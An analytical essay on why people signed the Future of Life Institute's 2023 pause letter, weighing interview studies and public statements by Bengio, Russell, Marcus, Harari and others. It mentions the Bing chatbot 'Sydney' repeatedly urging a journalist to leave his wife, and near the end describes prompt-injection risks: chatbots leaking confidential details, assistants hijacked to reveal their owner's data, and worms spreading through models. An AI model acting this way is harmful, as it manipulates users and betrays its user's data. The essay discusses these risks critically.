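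Tegmark wrote that people in the field were reluctant to discuss the subject because companies feared regulation and researchers feared losing funding. He also mentioned the fear of seeming like a Luddite to Albergotti. These fears explain why a worried researcher might have kept quiet, but they do not explain FLI's choice of words, because Tegmark did not say that FLI chose its wording with them in mind.

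The drafters' other explanations only partly account for the letter's wording. Tallinn's description of the rush helps explain why the text is loose, but a hurried author could just as easily have written a blunt letter about extinction. FLI wrote in its FAQ that it wanted "all concerned stakeholders" to be able to contribute to making AI beneficial, and that it did not think full consensus on the difficult issues was possible. That is closer to a reason for the broad wording, although FLI gave it only after publication.

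FLI probably kept the wording broad to attract more signatures, but this is an inference. When Tallinn described how FLI drafted the letter, he talked about speed and the six months but not about toning down the danger. The inference rests on FLI's need for many signatures to create common knowledge. A letter that read like Tegmark's essay would probably have put off people like Peter Stone, who signed although existential dangers did not worry him personally. Labenz called the letter a "big tent committee sort of document" in a question to Tallinn, who answered without disputing the description.

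The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) account of the letter's results also suggests that its concern was narrower than the letter's wording. *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, an FLI newsletter from September 2023, credited the letter with "kickstarting the conversation around existential risks from AI". It used a term found only in the letter's footnotes instead of mentioning jobs or propaganda, which the letter names outright. By 2025 FLI was publicly calling for a ban on superintelligence. The letter may have made the subject easier to raise, as Tegmark had hoped, though two more years of progress in AI would have done so anyway.

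A simpler explanation is that FLI listed several harms because it was worried about them all. In the newsletter that mentions existential risks, FLI also warned the organisers of Britain's summit against focusing only on those risks or only on current events. That month, Brakel spoke to Hurst about his concerns over AI in the command of nuclear weapons and over who should be liable when a hospital buys a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. Tegmark could think extinction mattered most and still want other people to work on bias and unemployment, as he said he did.

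Some of FLI's allies apparently thought that even this letter went too far. Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI, said on FLI's own podcast (*Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*) that FLI would never have published the letter if it had listened to what everybody in the AI safety community was telling it. Elmore was speaking as an outsider and named nobody, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Tegmark's picture of a field nervous about raising the subject in public.

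FLI was probably not hiding its fears, whatever its reasons for the letter's wording. Within about a month of the letter, Tegmark described human extinction in a major magazine and Tallinn gave his odds of annihilation on a podcast. Anyone who followed the two men closely could have known what worried them most, but someone who read only the letter before signing it might not have.

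## What did early signatories tell interviewers?

In April and May 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed. Almost none had expected a pause, and few gave human extinction as their main worry. But many objected that companies were releasing systems whose behaviour nobody could explain or reliably control. So a person could sign for a reason close to alignment difficulty without believing AI might end humanity.

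### Who answered

The two students wrote the study for an MIT course, and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, as well as nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, because they expected emails from an MIT address to get through to the latter. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of 26 per cent. They interviewed 21 people and offered written questionnaires to those without time for an interview. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

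The sample is small, and the people in it chose to reply. People who signed with reservations may have been keener to explain them than those who simply agreed with the letter, in which case the study makes early signatories look more doubtful than they were. MIT is also overrepresented. At least six of the 27 contributors thanked by name had worked or studied there or at the Broad Institute, which MIT shares with Harvard. Nearly all the dated contributions are from 20 April to 8 May, after weeks of public argument about the letter, so people were explaining their signatures with some hindsight.

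One contributor, Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president, had not signed the letter. Struckman and Kupiec mention this in the full paper, but their shorter version in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes all 37 contributors as signatories. The individual statements are more reliable than any generalisation from them, because the interviewees read and approved how the students represented their views.

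### Signing without agreeing

Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research and development firm, said he had not expected or hoped for a six-month pause and did not believe any other signatory had expected one. His claim about the others was too sweeping, since Tallinn gave a pause double-digit odds the same month. But none of the signatories the students spoke to was confident that a pause would happen.

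Some signatories disagreed with much more than the six-month timetable. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, had weighed up the letter and decided that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

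Others did like the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit", and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn wanted more time for humanity to prepare. Struckman and Kupiec found that every signatory they heard from believed AI development was moving too fast.

Most hoped the letter would get somebody's attention. Reiner thought it gave cautious companies "some cover" for going slower, but Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance to build AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, hoped to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, had little faith in governments, which he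 thought saw technology mainly as a source of tax revenue.

Many signatories also wanted to reach the public. Baeza-Yates signed the letter despite disagreeing with its text, partly because its famous signatories were likely to attract attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

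These motives suit FLI's aim of showing how many people were worried, but they make the signatures poor evidence that people accepted any particular argument in the letter. Vardi's signature shows that he wanted AI to be a public issue, but his own account suggests that he mostly did not accept FLI's case for stopping large training runs.

### How many feared extinction?

Will Knight wrote in a WIRED report on the study, which MIT News quotes, that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". This is a fair reading of the paper, but the evidence for it is weaker than his wording suggests. Struckman and Kupiec wrote, "Nor did a large majority 'envision the apocalyptic scenario'" that parts of the letter warn about. They took the phrase about the apocalypse from one anonymous contributor and gave no count. They probably meant that most contributors rejected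 the scenario, but the sentence could also mean that those who accepted it fell short of a large majority.

The Communications of the ACM article uses more careful wording, stating that many interviewees were not "primarily concerned" about existential risks. That could include people who took extinction seriously but worried more about something else. Neither questionnaire included a direct question about extinction. Both included questions about whether AI would do more good than harm and whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, but someone could answer yes to both and still fear a small chance of catastrophe.

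"Few feared extinction" looks too strong, because six of the named contributors are also listed as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement on extinction: Vardi, Rosman, Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen and Alessandro Saffiotti. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reported the statement's release on 30 May, about three weeks after the last dated interview. The list does not show when each person signed, so some of the six may have become more worried after their interviews.

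They need not have changed their minds, though. Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" but would not say whether it was coming, and he wanted people to deal first with "the clear and present danger". Somebody with that view could consistently sign both documents, because a risk can deserve attention without being the most urgent one. The study therefore supports the claim that few contributors signed mainly out of concern about extinction, but it doesn't show that few took the possibility seriously.

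James Koppel, who trains professional software engineers, was one of the few who put extinction first. He argued that if powerful AI had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind, nobody should pursue it. He also thought the letter was meant to get as many people as possible on board "with some common ground". That fits the inference that FLI chose broad wording to attract signatures, but Koppel was not one of the letter's drafters.

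### What else worried them

Struckman and Kupiec sorted the signatories' concerns into a root problem, direct effects and indirect effects. The root problem was that developers did not understand their systems and released them carelessly. The direct effects came from how the systems behaved or how people used them, and the indirect effects were wider changes to work, wealth and the environment. The students chose these categories themselves and did not say how many people raised each concern.

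The first direct effect was misinformation. Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics. He also pointed out that respectable journalists retract their mistakes, and he did not know how to build anything similar into a chatbot. Vardi thought the damage had begun well before chatbots, when algorithms that choose content for profit left people seeing "different realities". Edwards imagined a time when nobody could believe anything they had not heard face to face. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said that society depends on this kind of trust and that losing enough of it could do huge damage.

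Several people worried about users becoming attached to chatbots. Perilli recalled ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that some users treated as a confidant, and said people had not changed since then but machines had become far more powerful. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, objected to products that presented ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Baeza-Yates mentioned a Belgian who had died by suicide, possibly after encouragement from a chatbot.

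The remaining direct effect was deliberate misuse. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing. Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings and demand ransoms. He also cited a study in which researchers used language models to synthesise ibuprofen, and thought somebody could easily do the same with more dangerous substances. Isola, an associate professor at MIT who had spent a year at OpenAI, was most worried about countries adapting the models for war. Kuo, the contributor who had not signed, regretted that his team at Microsoft had released facial recognition technology without foreseeing that governments could use it against their own citizens.

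Most interviewees mentioned job loss, which came up more often than any other indirect effect. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, felt "vaguely threatened" because "good enough" AI could replace people in many jobs without matching human thought. Perilli had spent his career in technology and had recently represented a large automation project at the software company Red Hat, but he said he had never before felt that jobs were at serious risk. Rosman thought mass unemployment could lead to violence, because people without work would have no stake in their society's success.

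The students overstated how much the contributors agreed about jobs. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that the experts were "universally concerned", but their full paper described Alejandro Bernardin, a postdoctoral researcher in Chile, as generally optimistic about the job market. Reiner expected a huge transformation, with some jobs disappearing and new kinds opening up. Still, perfectly obedient machines could cause the harm that contributors mentioned most widely.

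Winfield was angry about the treatment of the industry's hidden workers, such as content moderators in Kenya who looked at disturbing material for hours a day, without psychological support and for a tiny fraction of the average pay at Meta. Perilli did not want a small group of similar people in one place to decide how a model should respond to users around the world. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest nation states. An anonymous contributor asked whether society should keep leaving decisions about AI to "a limited number of tech executives", which is close to the letter's complaint about unelected leaders.

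Very few people brought up the environment. Winfield did, saying that DeepMind's program AlphaGo used 50 kilowatts to play Go for two hours, whereas a human player needed only an egg sandwich.

### Systems that nobody understands

The students traced nearly all of these fears to one source, which they illustrated with an exchange between Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck. Russell had asked whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was acting on them, and Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

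Many contributors also said that the systems in general were poorly understood. Saffiotti, who runs a robotics laboratory at Örebro University in Sweden, said people were building systems too complex to "understand and control" and might still use them in ways that directly affected human lives. Arvind Tiwary, an entrepreneur, said developers had built them with "trial and error and no theory". Barry Bentley, a lecturer in Cardiff, complained that nobody could scrutinise how the systems reasoned.

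Winfield called all of this "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things. Barto compared the industry to a civil engineer who builds a new kind of bridge and lets the public try it out. Barto had enjoyed unexpected behavior from programs in his early research, but that was in a laboratory, and it "doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world".

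Barto still held this view two years later. When the computing society ACM (2025) named him a joint winner of the Turing Award, he again used the bridge comparison to criticise companies that released untested software to millions of people. According to heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, he was not warning of a doomsday scenario. His 2023 complaint was therefore probably a settled opinion rather than an excuse he found after signing a controversial letter.

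Barto's and Winfield's objections to AI were technical, like those of an engineer who keeps people off a bridge because he cannot tell how much weight it will bear, even if a collapse would kill only a few of them. The sentence that MIT News took from WIRED leaves this part of the study out, so a reader could easily conclude that signatories who did not fear for humanity were worried only about jobs and propaganda.

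However, Struckman and Kupiec went further than their evidence allows when they traced the other concerns to the same root, writing in Communications of the ACM that "every concern stemmed from the same source". That is plausible for chatbots that invent facts or form harmful bonds with users. It is less plausible for phishing, where the system does what the criminal wants, although a company that understood its model better might be able to block more misuse. It fails for Winfield's moderators, whose pay and working conditions would be no better if Meta understood its algorithms perfectly. Struckman and Kupiec themselves attributed job loss to the speed and power of the technology, and the concentration of power to markets in which the winners take most of the gains.

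Their root problem also combines two complaints that need different remedies. Developers do not know how to look inside a large model and check what it will do, and only research can change that. They also release models after too little testing, which a company could correct at once if it were willing to fall behind its rivals. Winfield's railway comparison is mainly about haste. Saffiotti's remark is about the limits of what anyone knew, and only this lack of knowledge supports the claim that alignment was unsolved.

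Few of the contributors spoke about alignment in the strict sense. Barto did when he talked about the difficulty of specifying objectives. Most of the others said that nobody understood the systems, which corresponds to "understand" in the letter's phrase "understand, predict, or reliably control". The students connected this concern to alignment by arguing that developers who don't know why a system acts as it does will find it hard to tell it what they want. Their argument is reasonable, but it comes more from the students than from the contributors.

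One item in the questionnaires separated alignment from misuse by asking people how far they agreed, from one to five, that "Unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI." Struckman and Kupiec charted the answers in an appendix but drew no conclusion from them in their text. Even a lopsided result would have been limited evidence, because few people answered and the question was about their general concerns, not their reasons for signing.

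### What they wanted done

No signatory in the study thought AI should be left entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Winfield said regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to inspect a model's training data and methods, but he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Vardi, Isola and an anonymous contributor, with varying certainty, raised the possibility of treating advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons.

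Several early signatories wanted different restrictions from those FLI proposed. Rosman saw no need for the public to have access to "ridiculously large models", and Isola would have been more comfortable if AI development took place only in research. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that did not hinder research. The training pause FLI proposed would have done nearly the opposite, stopping laboratories from building larger models while leaving GPT-4 on sale to anyone. The signatories' preferences make sense if their main objection was to the release of poorly understood products.

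Rosman suggested one measure similar to FLI's, a limit on the size of models trained for certain domains. Koppel did not think any system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, so a six-month pause would not have been enough for him.

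## What reasons did well-known signatories publish?

Most of the well-known signatories who published their reasons in the spring of 2023 wrote about what people might do with AI, or about companies releasing unreliable systems too fast. Few gave unsolved alignment as their main reason. It mattered a great deal to Stuart Russell and probably most of all to Nate Soares, but Yoshua Bengio mentioned it only as a risk that was harder to predict. After signing, Bengio came to see it as a central danger.

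The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQ that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The signatories' own statements are therefore much better evidence of why they signed. But most signatories who published statements wrote them after critics had attacked the letter, so they had some reason to present whichever worry was easiest to defend.

### The two experts FLI consulted

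In his April 2023 post about the letter, Bengio cited two broader harms when explaining why he had signed. He wrote that machines could now converse with people and pretend to be human, and that somebody could misuse this power for political purposes "at the expense of democracy". He also feared that more powerful tools would concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries, which would endanger democracy, global security and competitive markets.

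Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but unexpectedly fast progress had changed his mind. ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer, and he thought they might abandon the habits of transparency and open science they had built over a decade. He added that laws and institutions would need time to catch up.

He did mention misalignment, writing that nobody could guarantee that someone would not soon develop autonomous systems whose behaviour deviated from human goals and values. But he described systems that are "harmful despite the programmers' objectives" as a longer-term risk, harder to predict than disinformation, and asked only that people study both. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought the likely danger was what people could do with GPT-4 and its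 successors, through bad intentions or ignorance of the consequences.

Bengio also distanced himself from long-termism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He disagreed with much of what long-termists had written about existential risk. He thought that long-term risks were important but that people had to weigh them by their probability, and that harm to people already alive was more tangible.

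Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the letter in the Observer on 2 April. His research centre's notice of the article, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023), gives two main points: companies had let loose systems with abilities beyond human capacity, and governments must step in if those companies refused to see the risks. The headline ended with "It must be controlled", which could equally mean technical control over a machine or government control over an industry.

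Russell separated the two more clearly that spring in an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos. When the host asked why he had signed, he said a powerful technology had arrived without regulation to match, and the world needed a pause so that "regulation can catch up". He brought up technical control when the host asked about AGI. He said companies should not build it unless they already knew how to control it and ensure that its effects on society were positive. He compared doing otherwise to an energy company that could not work out how to contain a nuclear reaction and decided to use uncontained explosions instead.

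He was "not too concerned at the moment" about GPT-4 going rogue, because he thought current language models were probably bad at long-term planning. He worried more about misuse. Somebody could have a model read a person's social media posts and then write an article designed to make that person less supportive of Ukraine. They could do this for a million people in a morning. Bengio feared very similar political misuse.

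Russell suspected, however, that models already had goals nobody had chosen for them. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing, and people write to win elections, sell things or persuade somebody to marry them. A system that acquired similar goals would imitate them better. He pointed to a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, even after Roose changed the subject to buying a rake. Russell admitted that there could be other explanations, but he thought this might be an early case of something that Bengio treated as a longer-term possibility.

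He also gave an example of how regulation and control depend on each other. He wanted the law to stop AI systems from giving patients unsupervised medical advice, as it stops unlicensed people. He expected companies to complain that this was very hard, and he agreed, because nobody knew how the systems worked. He described the best available method as saying "Bad Dog" when a model misbehaved, meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and developers train it towards the better ones. He thought a company that could not make its system follow the rules should not release it. An ordinary consumer-protection rule could therefore work as a ban while alignment was unsolved, but companies could comply with the same rule much more easily if they could reliably control their models.

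Russell worked on the problem of control before the letter and continued to raise it afterward. In July 2023, he told senators that his research over the past decade had focused on how people could "maintain power, forever" over entities more powerful than themselves (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He told TIME the same year that the important question was whether real general-purpose AI or a way of making it safe would come first, and that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to come first (Henshall, *Stuart Russell*).

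Russell and Bengio roughly agreed on the purpose of a pause, since both wanted to give governments time to act. They differed about what should happen before anyone built AGI. If developers had known how to align their systems in March 2023, Russell would have lost much of his objection to AGI, although he would still have wanted rules against misuse. The same knowledge would hardly have changed Bengio's published reasons for signing.

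### Marcus and "Mediocre AI"

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, had argued for years that large language models were unreliable and would not lead to general intelligence, and he still thought so when he signed. On the day the letter leaked, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", which was unreliable but which companies were deploying widely, rather than superintelligent machines beyond human control.

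Marcus argued that a system did not have to be clever to cause serious problems, because what mattered most was power, and power often came down to access. In principle, one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to connect language models to almost any software, even though the models tended to make things up. Marcus also worried that criminals and terrorists would use such models, and cited a report on how they might do so, which the European police agency Europol had published the day before.

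On 5 April he gave a similar account in the Marketplace interview *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023). His most immediate concern was the 2024 American election, which he expected to be a "train wreck" because people could flood it with convincing fake news stories. When the interviewer suggested that malicious people worried him more than malicious machines, he said this was "100% true", but added that nobody really had control of the machines even now. He said ChatGPT was "like a bull in a china shop", powerful and reckless, and that companies were giving such systems more and more authority.

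Marcus therefore had two kinds of reason. He worried about fake news stories written to order, which are a broader harm, and about a reckless model with access to important software, which is a problem of control. He wrote that "The real issue is control" when he compared his own fears with those of people who worried about self-improving machines. He is one of the clearest examples of a signatory who thought control was unsolved but did not think superintelligence was near. Andrew Barto and Alan Winfield took much the same position in the interview study.

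Marcus was worried about AI, but in a post from early April he wrote that the "real reason" he signed was that it was time for people "to speak up in a coordinated way". He did not think the moratorium had a realistic chance. By the time he saw the text, it was final and about thirty significant people had signed it. He signed despite disliking its hype about AGI and its threshold, which nobody could apply because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4.

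A month before the letter, Gary Marcus had proposed a different moratorium with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament. They wanted to ban wide deployment of AI, but not research, until regulators had an approval process like the one for medicines. That proposal fits his worry about unreliable products far better than a limit on training does. He signed FLI's letter anyway because he thought building a coalition was more important.

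Marcus is less reliable on other people's reasons. In late March, he wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many signatories were worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. That was true of Bengio. But in his April post, Marcus listed Russell and the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna among signatories who had nothing to do with the long-term risk movement around FLI. Krakovna co-founded FLI, as Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* mentions, and Russell had spent a decade working on how to keep control over machines more powerful than people.

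Marcus did not sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). This fits what he had said in March and April.

### Harari's fear of language, and Soares's fear of the machines

Yuval Noah Harari described his worries about AI in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), dated 24 March, before the letter was public. His co-authors were Tristan Harris, who also signed the letter, and Aza Raskin, both founders of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. When they wrote it, they were not yet defending a controversial signature. But the essay does not mention the letter, so it is evidence of what worried them, not a direct explanation of why Harari or Harris signed.

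Harari and his co-authors argued that language is the "operating system" of human culture, because people make laws, money, religions and friendships out of words. They said language models had now mastered language, so machines could shape most of the stories, laws and policies people encountered. Machines could also exploit people's weaknesses and form intimate relationships with them, and would not need physical violence to gain control. In their view, democracy would break down because it is a conversation, and people cannot hold one if they cannot trust the language. Harari made the same argument on his own a month later in The Economist, writing that the threat to civilisation came from "an unexpected direction" (Harari, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*).

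Their example was social media, which they called humanity's first contact with AI. Fairly primitive programs had chosen which posts people saw, selecting those that got the most engagement. They argued that this increased polarisation and damaged mental health, and that nobody had fixed it because too many institutions had become entangled with the technology. They did not want to repeat the experience with language models.

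Harari and colleagues used the language of alignment when they asked why anyone should believe that humanity could manage "aligning these new forms of A.I. to our benefit". But by "our" they meant humanity, not the company that built a system or the person using it. They expected companies to keep using AI for profit and power. A feed that keeps people scrolling does roughly what its owner wants, so it is aligned in the narrower sense. Most of their argument would still apply if developers could make any system do what they intended.

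They opened with a survey of AI researchers, half of whom had put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI at 10 per cent or more, and compared building AI to boarding a plane whose engineers gave it those odds of crashing. They also wanted people to "master A.I. before it masters us". Their practical request was for time to upgrade "19th-century institutions", but Mollman (2023) pointed out in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* that they offered no specific ideas for regulation.

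Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a very different reason, though the only account of it here is brief and second-hand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the letter in the days after it appeared, wrote that Soares signed because it was "a step in the right direction". Soares thought the letter did not go far enough and agreed more with the TIME essay by his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. That essay was about unsolved alignment, so Soares's reason depended on alignment more clearly than anyone else's.

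Soares did not necessarily expect researchers to solve alignment during a pause. By 2024, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should instead find ways to enhance human intelligence. He may not yet have held this view in March 2023. Even so, someone can think alignment is the whole problem and still value a six-month pause mainly as a precedent for stopping.

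### Did Seth Lazar sign?

The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, would be an interesting case if he signed, because two months after the letter he publicly doubted that extinction from AI should be a priority. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, listed him among the signatories on the evening of 28 March, when the list still contained false names. He probably did sign, since a prankster would have had little reason to choose him, but the listing alone does not confirm it.

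In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They accepted that a future system might go rogue, but argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do the same kinds of harm, and could do so much earlier. They also thought the greatest risks of technology had historically come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. They wrote that if industry leaders really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once.

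None of this contradicts the pause letter, which they did not mention. They wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere favoured building "god-like AI". That is close to FLI's complaint about unelected tech leaders. If Lazar did sign, he could have done so for those reasons, which do not depend on whether anyone can control the AI.

### The charge that rivals wanted to catch up

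Some critics thought that the published reasons were a cover for commercial ones. On 30 March, Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI. He argued that a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 would hold back OpenAI, which had the leading model, while others caught up, and that many signatories had listed affiliations with companies that needed the time. If the drafters had really wanted to reduce the risks, he wrote, they could have set the threshold much lower and asked for a longer pause.

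Elon Musk is the most obvious target for suspicion of self-interest. He incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, and announced it in July. His foundation was also a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which called it the primary donor before a correction. A new company with no large model would have lost nothing from a pause, and could have spent the six months hiring people and buying chips.

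This is good evidence that Musk stood to gain, but much weaker evidence that he signed for that reason. Marcus wrote at the time that, as far as he could tell, Musk mainly feared computers that rapidly and radically improved themselves. The dates are compatible with Musk starting his own laboratory because he had that fear and did not trust other laboratories, but also with him finding the fear useful in business.

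Emad Mostaque's company, Stability AI, also competed with OpenAI. His public doubts about a six-month pause would be strange if he was counting on the delay to help his company, although a mild reservation would have done him little harm.

Marcus answered the attacks on Musk by saying that people should judge the letter by its contents, and that the real news was how many unlikely allies had signed. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the question about Musk. Bengio came closer to addressing the commercial issue. He wrote that less cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT, and that many people in the industry were probably hoping for regulation that would level the playing field. So he saw helping OpenAI's more careful rivals as one benefit of a slowdown.

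The threshold is also poor evidence of a plot, because any rule against going beyond the most powerful existing model helps developers who are behind. FLI chose the threshold before most signatories saw the text. The advantage might also have been small. Mowshowitz thought a six-month pause would not seriously reduce OpenAI's lead, since the company could keep collecting data, refining GPT-4 and improving its techniques, and would then train a better successor when the pause ended.

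The charge may be true of some signatories who had their own companies. If so, they signed because of neither alignment difficulty nor broader harms, and their signatures don't support either reading of the letter.

### How Bengio changed his mind

In the summer of 2023, Bengio described how his views had shifted in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument about misalignment, but thought it would only become relevant in the distant future. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 were far better than he expected. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

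He said he signed the letter after realising that language models had absorbed a lot of knowledge about people and society, which bad actors could one day exploit with catastrophic results. Somebody with little money or skill could also make an innocent-looking model malicious by training it on a small amount of extra data. This reason still concerns misuse, and it matches what he wrote in April. By his account, he started reading more about AI safety only afterwards, and then concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", which he called critically important.

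The sequence is somewhat unclear, because Bengio wrote that his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring, and he had already mentioned systems that deviate from human goals in his April post. But he gave misuse as his reason for signing in both accounts, even though by the second he was much more worried about control and could easily have changed his explanation to match.

He later went further in the same direction. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI without goals of its own, and signed FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. He kept his other concerns as well. The second International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, appeared in early 2026 and covers criminal misuse and effects on jobs as well as loss of control.

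By his own account, Bengio's reason for signing the pause letter was not that nobody could control AI agents, though readers who knew only this later work would probably guess that it was. Later views are a bad guide to why someone signed, partly because people learn things, and the letter may have contributed to Bengio's later views by starting months of argument about these risks. Russell is more likely to have held the same views in March 2023, because he had been writing about control for years. But when asked directly why he had signed, he talked about regulation.

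| Signatory | Main reason in spring 2023 | Does it need alignment to be unsolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Political misuse, concentration of power and the pace of change | No |
| Russell | Time for regulation to catch up, and no AGI without a way to control it | Partly: the condition on AGI does |
| Marcus | Misinformation, and unreliable systems with too much access | Partly: the unreliability does |
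| Harari | Manipulation of culture and politics through language | Mostly not |
| Soares | A first step towards stopping more powerful AI (second-hand) | Yes |
| Musk | Apparently, machines that improve themselves (second-hand) | Probably |
| Mostaque | Unclear; he doubted that six months was the best idea | Unclear |
| Lazar, if he signed | Misuse and concentration of power (from his article in May) | No |

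## Did the letter put distant catastrophe ahead of present harm?

Most of the well-known signatories said they were worried about misuse or unreliable products, but many critics read the letter as science fiction about runaway machines and thought it drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The text partly supports this reading, because FLI never says that an AI system has harmed anybody and doesn't mention discrimination, underpaid workers or artists whose work companies took. However, FLI asks about propaganda and jobs before nonhuman minds, and it requests several measures that the critics also wanted. Later experiments found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms.

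### The right topics in a futuristic form

In the week the letter came out, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a detailed criticism in AI Snake Oil, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were among the main risks of AI, but argued that FLI had chosen a speculative version of each and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

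They took FLI's question about propaganda to mean malicious disinformation campaigns. They doubted that language models would make these much worse, because the hard part is getting people to see falsehoods, not writing them. They had seen no prominent campaign that used an open-source model, though good enough ones had been around for a while. They were more worried about honest users who trusted a chatbot too much. Language models learn to produce plausible sentences, not true ones, and people tend to over-rely on automated systems. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

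This is the least convincing of their contrasts, because FLI's question also mentions "untruth", which covers CNET's mistakes. FLI also wanted developers to make existing systems "more accurate", which would help people reading financial advice but do nothing to stop propagandists.

On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan thought FLI had taken OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 at face value, although a model that passes a bar exam may still be of little use in a law office. They called this "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's power and so helps the company selling it. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies, not to make every job obsolete. Companies had already built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.

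The letter's text mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan on this point. FLI mentions neither the artists nor the content workers. Its line about unelected tech leaders concerns companies' power over society's decisions, not over their workers, and its request for institutions to cope with economic disruption concerns future losses. But they summarised FLI's worry as a forecast that language models would make all jobs obsolete, when FLI had only asked whether people should let that happen.

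On safety, they accepted that people should think about AI's long-term effects, but complained that "sci-fi worries" had taken resources from more pressing risks, such as security flaws in existing products. Users had found prompts that made nearly every released chatbot leak confidential details. As companies connected models to other software, an attacker might get a personal assistant to reveal its owner's data or shut down a system. A worm might spread across the internet through language models. None of this required a more capable model than those already on sale.

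FLI says very little about such flaws. It wants AI systems to be "safe" and "robust", and it wants watermarking to help "track model leaks", but it means leaks of the models, not of users' data. Still, the example helps FLI's argument more than Kapoor and Narayanan allowed. An assistant that obeys an attacker is not doing what its user or developer intended, which is a small failure of alignment. FLI's claim that nobody could "reliably control" these systems was therefore already true of ordinary products in 2023.

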